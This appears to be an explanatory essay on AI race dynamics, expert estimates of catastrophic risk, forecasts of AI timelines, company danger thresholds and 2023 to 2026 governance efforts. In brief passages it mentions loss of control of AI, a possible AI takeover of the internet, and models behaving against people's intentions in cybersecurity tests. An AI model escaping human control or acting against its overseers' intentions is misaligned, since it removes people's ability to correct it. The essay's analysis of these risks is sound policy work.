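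Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The loser's payoff when the winner succeeds depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call enmity. If enmity is 0.9, a rival's success is worth 0.1, barely better than a disaster.

In the model's simplest case, the faster state always wins and both states know each other's capability. The leader can then choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the other state would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

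| Leader's advantage in capability | Enmity | Leader's spending on safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 1.0 | None |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50 per cent |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90 per cent |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.0 | None |

Learning about a rival can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. States that find they are far apart can take fewer risks, while states that find they are nearly level will cut corners on safety. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead matters. If luck plays a large part in who wins, cutting corners gains little and openness is safer. If a small lead decides the race, secrecy is safer, at least between bitter rivals. A race is safest, or at least as safe as under secrecy, when neither state knows even its own capability, because then neither can tell whether taking a risk would help it.

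Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a project nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to forty-four tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast fairly well when a bomb would be ready, and they then increased spending and sped up the work. In 2023 the three researchers thought advanced AI was decades away, so they recommended openness about capabilities and warned against hype. If governments now believe the last steps are clear and close, the same model implies that showing a hostile rival how close the race is could make things worse.

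The paper illustrates its model with historical cases, including the American missile buildup during the supposed missile gap and the American satellite programme, which sped up after Sputnik. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it. Argentina and Brazil, which everyone knew to be far behind the nuclear powers, stayed out of the race. These cases don't test the model, because there is only one for each combination of gap and secrecy, and each was chosen to fit. The two American cases also show a government building faster, whereas the model is about governments accepting a higher chance of an accident.

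The model also omits a kind of uncertainty that matters for AI. Its states are uncertain about each other but not about the danger, because each knows exactly how much safety its spending buys. A real government could spend 0.5 on safety, believe it had bought 0.9, and deploy the system in good faith.

### Safer technology, more risk

Making a technology safer doesn't always reduce the danger from it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state will deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, a state that is behind its rival waits until it has caught up if the two are only moderately hostile or if it is far behind. If they are very hostile and it is close behind, it deploys the technology straight away despite the risk, and the shared risk would fall if it caught up. Keeping a very hostile rival just behind could therefore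 leave both sides less safe.

They also studied risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system would give a government a benefit of 10 but has a 20 per cent chance of causing it a loss of 100 through a disaster. The expected loss is 20, so the government doesn't deploy the system and the risk is zero. If researchers cut the chance of disaster to 8 per cent, the expected loss falls to 8, so the government deploys the system and the risk rises from zero to 8 per cent. If the government had already been using the system, the same research would have cut the risk from 20 per cent to 8 per cent.

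*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, suggests that this may already have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. The method makes models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones than they otherwise would have. That is plausible, but it is hard to know what the companies would have released without the method.

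The effect should be smaller for a company that is already deploying the most capable system it can build, since it has no riskier system to switch to. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an online version of a related model, adds that some compensation is still likely if safer methods encourage researchers to develop even more powerful systems.

Nye's usability paradox describes a similar problem with nuclear weapons, since smaller warheads were more tempting to use. A danger that everyone can see keeps people away, and partly fixing it gives them less reason to stay away. This doesn't justify leaving AI systems unsafe, because competitors who intend to deploy them anyway gain a great deal from making them safer.

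### From students to governments

One objection is that a cabinet deciding about AI is nothing like a student deciding about €15. Using more senior players would answer only part of this objection, because the officers and diplomats in Schneider and colleagues' cyber wargame could also go home afterwards whatever they chose. The 2026 experiment with older adults only partly matches the earlier ones. Uncertainty about the target reduced contributions when the target was high but not when it was low, perhaps because the target's range was narrower than in earlier ten-round games.

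Unlike the students, governments can also talk for years, inspect each other, reward or punish each other, and meet repeatedly. Uncertainty about the target does seem to hurt cooperation less when players can respond to one another over ten rounds. In the Australian game, groups that got no warning still had a 42 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, compared with almost none in Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round game. Some of that difference comes from the set-up. The Australian target could be as low as zero, so even groups that contributed little had a fair chance of reaching it.

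Other differences make the real problem harder. The players were equals, so everyone could see what a fair share was. Dannenberg and colleagues found that groups which shared the burden evenly did much better when the target was very uncertain, but governments of unequal countries tend to favour whichever idea of fairness gives them the smallest burden. The players' chips were also pooled, so generous players could make up for one who gave nothing. If a single careless developer could cause an AI disaster, the others could not make up for it by being more careful.

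Most importantly, the students could see the wheel and knew the range the experimenters gave them was genuine. No neutral experimenter can tell Washington and Beijing where the danger from AI begins, and each may suspect that the other's experts are exaggerating the danger to slow a rival down.

We therefore can't infer how much uncertainty a government can tolerate from the amounts at which cooperation broke down in these games, such as a range of 20 chips around 150. The direction of the effect is more believable, because governments face the same incentives as the players. A government that can't tell whether one more step of restraint would make any difference has a reason to leave that step to someone else. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the climate negotiations look like this, with governments agreeing on a limit of two degrees and then promising too little to meet it. That fits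 their result, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that cutting emissions was expensive.

They advise against relying on fear of the disaster. When the natural penalty and the point where it begins are unclear, governments can set a clear penalty themselves, as they did when they banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the ozone treaty. A country that stays out then loses something definite, whatever it believes about the science. Red lines for AI would also need a penalty of this kind, because agreeing on where everyone should stop does not make the disaster begin there.

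## 2023 to 2026: what is uncertain about the harms of advanced AI

In the threshold experiments, one spin of a wheel settled everything the players did not know. People making decisions about advanced AI face many more unknowns, and they disagree about whether it will do severe harm, by what route, at what level of capability, when, to whom, and who would take the blame. In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included none of those details, which is probably why so many people could sign it.

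| What people don't know about AI | Kind of uncertainty | What leaders knew about nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether severe harm will happen | Impact, with "none" as one possible answer | Any large nuclear war would cause it |
| By what route | Mostly impact, since each route has its own worst case | Blast, fire and fallout |
| At what capability level | Threshold | One bomb could destroy a city, though nobody knew which step would start a war |
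| When | Threshold, measured in years | Within hours of a launch |
| To whom | Impact, since each government must guess its own share | Both sides, once both had weapons that could survive an attack |
| Who would take the blame | Neither, but it changes the cost to the person deciding | Almost certainly whoever launched |

Players in the laboratory had little reason to doubt that severe harm would happen if they missed the target, because missing it always lost them money. But a government can decide that the worst outcomes of AI will never happen.

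The ways advanced AI could cause a disaster are harder to picture than those of nuclear war were. Nobody knew what would start a nuclear war, but every path led to the same destruction, whereas AI could cause different kinds of harm. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) lists biological weapons, cyber attacks on infrastructure, market manipulation, the spread of false information and even a takeover of the internet. A filter that stops a model from answering questions about pathogens does not prevent market manipulation, so a government can take one danger seriously and remain unprepared for the others.

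A president who ordered a nuclear strike would be clearly responsible and would expect retaliation against their own country. Gibbons points out that harm from AI comes "downstream", when other people misuse a system after its release. The developer can then blame the user. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, the user may also have removed its safeguards. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes removing them as cheap and easy.

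### How likely experts think a disaster is

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a one in ten chance to AI causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question covered any way this might happen, and 10 per cent when it covered only people losing control of AI. Different researchers answered each version, but losing control is just one of the ways it might happen, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The answers are therefore better evidence that researchers are worried than of any particular probability.

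The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found experts divided over loss of control. Some estimates have since become more alarming. Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, said in November 2026 that the risk of losing control within the next year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano put it well above 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed.

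Companies usually describe the risk in words. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publishes a safety report called a system card with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against people's intentions as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic explained that it raised the rating because it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

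In 1961 the Joint Chiefs could tell Kennedy's staff roughly how many people the war plan would kill. Their figure may have been wrong, but officials could argue about it and compare it with other plans. A "low" risk from advanced AI could mean one chance in fifty or one in ten thousand, and a government weighing that risk against a rival's progress needs to know which.

### When it might happen

Forecasts for the arrival of powerful AI now range from 2027 to the 2040s. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers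 without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

The most influential evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about 1.9 times as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure from 1.3 to 3. With the same 80 per cent share, AI alone would then have raised the pace to between about 1.2 and 2.6 times its earlier level.

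One of the things Anthropic looks for is a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the company's internal measures did not show one. METR's range includes a doubling, so its estimate can't show whether Anthropic has reached that point.

The AI Futures Project had revised its forecasts several times that year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later corrected to about 75. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*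 that their forecasts had hardly changed. At that point, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the speed-up that METR's report implied three months later.

The model gave a 4 per cent chance to something that then seems to have happened, so it is probably wrong somewhere. The forecasters accept this and say they don't yet know where. They also used several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the model alone. Still, a government that had planned around the August forecast would have needed new plans in November.

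Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. He debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives 2040 as Erdil's median date for full automation. The two disagree less than the gap between 2027 and 2040 suggests, because automating all work is harder than automating AI research.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
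|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35 to 65 per cent |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | About 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that gives AI better than any human expert before 2029 | More than 50 per cent |
| Erdil | The same event | About 20 per cent |

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself without more computers. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI does the research, each generation will help build a better one quickly, and progress will probably accelerate a lot. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that this loop could continue for long on a fixed supply of chips and data. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, thinks the effects of AI will be like those of other technologies unless something like self-improvement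 makes it different. He takes that possibility seriously, but he doesn't expect any single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work overnight.

Suppose, using invented figures for losses and costs, that a precaution would avert a loss of 10 if powerful AI arrives before 2029 and would otherwise be wasted. Erdil puts the probability of that arrival at 20 per cent, which makes the precaution worth 2, while Kokotajlo's 50 per cent makes it worth 5. Both should support the precaution if it costs 1, but only Kokotajlo should if it costs 3. Their disagreement over timing therefore matters little for cheap measures but a great deal for expensive ones, such as a long pause in building.

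Uncertainty about the harms also affects when to pause. Erdil thinks it is too early, and Patel published the debate under the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." This applies the crystal ball argument to AI, since it assumes restraint will last only if people can see what they are avoiding. Christiano gives a strong reason against waiting. He fears that companies would have a lot to lose by slowing down in the middle of a rapid advance, because somebody could steal the systems or the methods for building them. He also doubts that companies would detect a problem in time through their risk assessments. If he is right, the danger may become obvious only when it is too late for an orderly pause.

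### Where the danger from biology begins

Companies have set more explicit danger thresholds for biological weapons than for most other risks. Anthropic uses two, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic judged in September, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later it reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5, partly because that model still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1.

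Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model to write scientific plans in sixteen hours. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders thought the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how new its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2.

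Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. He thinks each model looks like a modest improvement on the last, and he isn't convinced that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its assessment of misaligned models, and lists the possibility of their abilities changing suddenly with scale.

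The point at which AI is considered dangerous has also changed. Anthropic (2023) revised the policy that sets its thresholds four times between February and May 2026. The May revision changed the threshold for new weapons, and the company said the new version would track the real threat better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help people make such weapons. The new definition may well be better, but nobody could revise the definition of a nuclear explosion in this way.

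A laboratory trial suggests that the AI models of 2025 were less dangerous than many people feared. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to attempt five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

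Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. Specialists and practised forecasters had expected 27 and 12 per cent. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and the people with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went by.

However, the trial can't show that AI made no difference. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells, succeeding 69 per cent of the time against 55, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

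AI helped much more when the work took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. So part of the disagreement about biological risk is about how much of the difficulty lies in hands-on skill and how much in knowledge that a model can supply.

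The trial by Hong and colleagues does not contradict Anthropic's judgement that its 2026 models have reached CB-1, because it tested models more than a year older and most of its participants had less background than the person in Anthropic's definition. But nobody has run a comparable public trial with the newer models, so Anthropic's judgement rests mainly on indirect tests.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes case studies, published by Anthropic, in which scientific researchers misused its models. The danger depends on the safeguards as well as on the model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months.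 A company could therefore misjudge the danger even if it is right about what its model can do.

gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement make a company more likely to conclude that a model has not reached a threshold, because the company declares that it has only when the evidence is good. That is plausible, but Anthropic has sometimes taken precautions when the tests were unclear. In 2025 it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 although it wasn't sure that the model needed them.

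### Benefits now, harms later

These uncertainties matter more because AI has much to offer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two solved problems in the physics of black holes and three working electronic devices that the model designed from scratch. Customers can buy these abilities today. Nobody can describe a catastrophe the same model might cause in nearly as much detail.

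Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, explains that developers are pulled towards building because each gets the whole profit from its own system but bears only part of the harm. Suppose releasing a system earns a developer 10 and does 100 of damage, shared equally among all developers. With two developers, each would lose 50 from its own release and so hold back, but with twenty, each would lose only 5 and go ahead.

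The arithmetic suits damage that people can divide, such as losses from fraud, but not a disaster that kills everyone, because a company head would die however many competitors he had. In that case, the temptation to build the system comes from believing that somebody else will build it anyway, as in Tan's model of a race. Dasdan also compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and finds it less favourable to cooperation on most of them. He assigned the ratings himself, so they are more useful as a list of obstacles than as a measurement.

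It is also hard to limit the dangerous uses of a general-purpose technology without losing the good ones. Klyman and Piliero note that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and that this clear line makes it much easier to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. But an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone but gives Mythos only to organisations it has approved.

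Companies make most of these decisions. Klyman and Piliero counted 51 notable AI models produced by firms in 2023 and two produced by governments. Gibbons compares the head of an AI company with an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. But a president has no shareholders pressing for a launch and loses no market share by holding back. A company head who delays a release suffers commercially at once, while any harm the delay prevented remains invisible.

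Governments may not be able to tell when a rival has crossed a line, either. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test, but some senior American officials still refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that nothing comparable will reveal the first superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. People may take time to agree that it exists. In terms of the crystal ball argument, the two sides would lack shared knowledge of the present as well as the future.

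The essay also points out that Hiroshima showed the world what the bomb did in a single morning, while technologies such as electricity took decades to spread. Delay makes harm easier to ignore. If a company discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a loss of 100 ten years away counts as only 39 today. But delay also gives people time to notice and correct mistakes, which Jervis thought leaders would lack in a nuclear war. This is an advantage for AI as long as the harm is reversible, but people would lose that advantage if they lost control of AI systems.

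### Nuclear danger was uncertain too

The contrast with nuclear weapons is weaker if we compare AI with the bomb of 1945. The bomb's makers did not foresee the firestorms or the scale of the fallout, and leaders on both sides of the Cold War needed another ten years to reach a common view of what a war would mean. The evidence about AI may improve in the same way. But it took the destruction of two cities and a series of enormous tests to settle the argument about nuclear weapons, and AI developers cannot safely test a loss of control at full scale.

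Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack make a better comparison in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024. They think the 2023 statement on extinction encourages "all-or-nothing thinking" by likening AI to the sudden destruction of a nuclear war. In their view, AI is more like nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked out the sun. Its damage would spread through connected systems, such as the climate and then the harvests, in ways that are hard to predict. They already see this kind of disruption in disinformation and political polarisation.

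Nuclear winter is a useful case because scientists have argued over it for more than forty years. In 1983 Carl Sagan suggested the danger might begin between 500 and 2,000 warheads. Other researchers soon calculated a milder cooling, and critics called Sagan an alarmist. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) was still asking experts whether a nuclear war could safely stay below any such threshold.

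Yet fear of nuclear winter may have influenced leaders. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, says it helped persuade the American and Soviet leaders to cut their arsenals, and Gorbachev later said something similar about himself. If so, this is a rare case of restraint in building that came partly from a disputed danger. But Gorbachev also wanted to save money, and it is hard to say how much the fear of nuclear winter added. More importantly, everyone already agreed that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe even if it didn't change the climate, and there is no similar agreement about a disaster from AI.

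The Bulletin also asks whether research on smaller nuclear wars, which might not cause a nuclear winter, makes such wars more likely. AI thresholds raise the same problem. When a company sets a threshold for danger, people treat anything below it as safe, even if the company is unsure where the threshold should be.

Not knowing how bad things could get can also make people more careful. A certain loss of 10 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 have the same average, but a cautious government would spend more to avoid the second. In a 2009 argument about climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman said that a small chance of an almost unlimited loss can outweigh everything else. Nobody can put an upper limit on the harm from AI, so his argument seems to apply to it at least as strongly.

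But a government may also see no limit to the harm from losing the AI race. The Modern War Institute's essay quotes a prediction that the only country with superintelligence could overpower its rivals as the Spanish overpowered the Aztecs. A leader who believes this has two unlimited losses to fear and can't use Weitzman's argument to decide which to fear more.

Because Anthropic was unsure how close its models were to CB-2, it kept its expanded biological safeguards on the versions it sold to the public. It took this precaution without halting sales.

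## 2023 to 2026: how governments and companies have acted on AI risk

If people hold back only from disasters they can picture, we would expect governments and companies to have acted firmly on the AI harms they could see and hesitantly on those they could only speculate about. Between 2023 and 2026, they mostly acted this way. But pressure from rivals, shareholders or voters might have been enough on its own to make them hesitate.

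### Warnings in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

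The letter at least gave a clear stopping point, but nobody could show that disaster began just above GPT-4. A company that stopped there alone would have fallen behind its competitors without knowing whether it had prevented any harm.

The extinction statement of 30 May asked for much less, and its signers were more powerful. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among them. Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signers in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included top executives of three leading AI companies, which continued developing AI after the statement.

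Disagreement about the danger can't explain why these executives carried on, unless they signed something they didn't believe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed, and later gave his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The British and Americans reasoned in much the same way about a German bomb.

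Governments have responded mainly by trying to learn more. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and ten other countries have since created similar bodies. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. However, it has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but none of these rules sets a capability at which all developers must stop.

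### The race in Washington and Paris

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Washington Times (2024) described the goal as surpassing anything China had created. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power.

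The commission can only advise, so its recommendation was not binding, but the recommendation suggests that vividness can work against restraint. Members of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project had achieved and could easily imagine China getting there first. People who worried about losing control of AI had no comparable event to point to.

Three months later, governments met in Paris for an AI summit. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that over-regulation could hold the industry back. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, though Britain objected that it was too vague and ignored national security. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, describes an opening address that dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Companies had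 to present their safety plans in nearby hotels, while President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised more than most companies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 set capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. This commitment applied whatever its competitors did.

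Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. It said it had always expected that one company could not put some of the later safeguards in place alone. It had relied on the crystal ball argument, hoping that by the time it needed those safeguards "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help.

The company gave several reasons why this had not worked. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies had given ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and RAND had judged in a report that the strongest level of protection against the theft of models was "currently not possible".

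Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". One executive told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

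By Anthropic's account, uncertainty about the danger was one cause among several. Companies choose which reasons they publish, and Anthropic blamed almost everyone but itself. The most informative detail seems to be that uncertainty had not stopped Anthropic from adding biological safeguards in May 2025, which it could do alone and at a reasonable cost. Uncertainty had only made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

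Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also wait if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. But it promises no delay in a close race with a careless competitor. The promises also depend on how close competitors are and whether AI has already doubled the pace of progress, both of which are hard to know. METR's estimate could not settle the question about the pace of progress.

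According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers also cited the withdrawn promise. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

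By then Anthropic was itself asking for a slowdown. In June it had wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In September Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer.

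On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait fourteen days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on the announcement, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate and compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than slow down slightly.

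Häggström supposes that reaching the most dangerous level would take six more generations of models. Six waits of fourteen days total twelve weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total one to one and a half years. Even the longer waits would not stop anyone, only allow more time for safety research, which is Amodei's stated purpose. Amodei and his critic both think nobody can see where the edge is, but they draw different conclusions.

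The delay is still an example of restraint in building, since Anthropic gave something up without any agreement with its competitors. But the delay is small, and Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment, so the company can presumably end it at any time.

### Three proposals in one month

In November 2026 France, the United Nations and Britain each tried to get governments to act together.

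| Proposal | What it asks for | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 9 November | Shared methods for testing models, alerts about serious incidents, ways to shut models down | Signers have made promises, with no deadlines, penalties or common limits on risk |
| António Guterres, UN secretary-general, 23 November | A global framework within a year, with independent oversight | Nothing |
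| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks, protection from misuse | Nothing yet; Britain hopes the G20 will agree to it in 2027 |

The Paris Call, which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is the most detailed. In it, developers commit to disclosing their models' known risks and to building in ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. They will support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On sharing warnings, the signers agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

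The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new signers, which probably explains the extra governments. The Dutch version also includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the same sentence in the Canadian version does not.

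The absence of the United States, China, Google and Meta from the Paris Call matters more than the list of those who signed, though the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was too weak. Countries outside the ozone treaty faced a trade ban, but staying out of the Paris Call carries no penalty. Less than four weeks after the meeting, eight European groups agreed in Paris to work together to "win the AI race", according to *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (Euronews, 2026).

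In September 2025, more than 300 prominent people, including former heads of state, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global agreement on AI oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). As of December 2026, governments had not agreed on the limits requested in the 2025 call.

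Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, based his proposal on a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose experts wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI could outpace people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he told a parliamentary committee the world could not wait for the G20 summit of November 2027. Yet his government will seek an international agreement before it introduces an AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain could require companies to share their models with the institute without such an agreement but, like Anthropic, it is reluctant to go first.

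### Harms that people could see

Burnham also faced a more immediate problem, a cyberattack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. He said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences, and promised to pass a bill requiring operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face fines.

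On the same day, Burnham responded to a cyberattack with orders and a bill, but to a possible loss of control with only a call for talks. This fits the hypothesis well. However, Britain gives up no advantage over other countries by defending a pensions department, and doing so helps whether or not they do the same. The attack also did not prompt his call for talks, because he had announced his G20 plan two months earlier, as Stanciuc reported in September.

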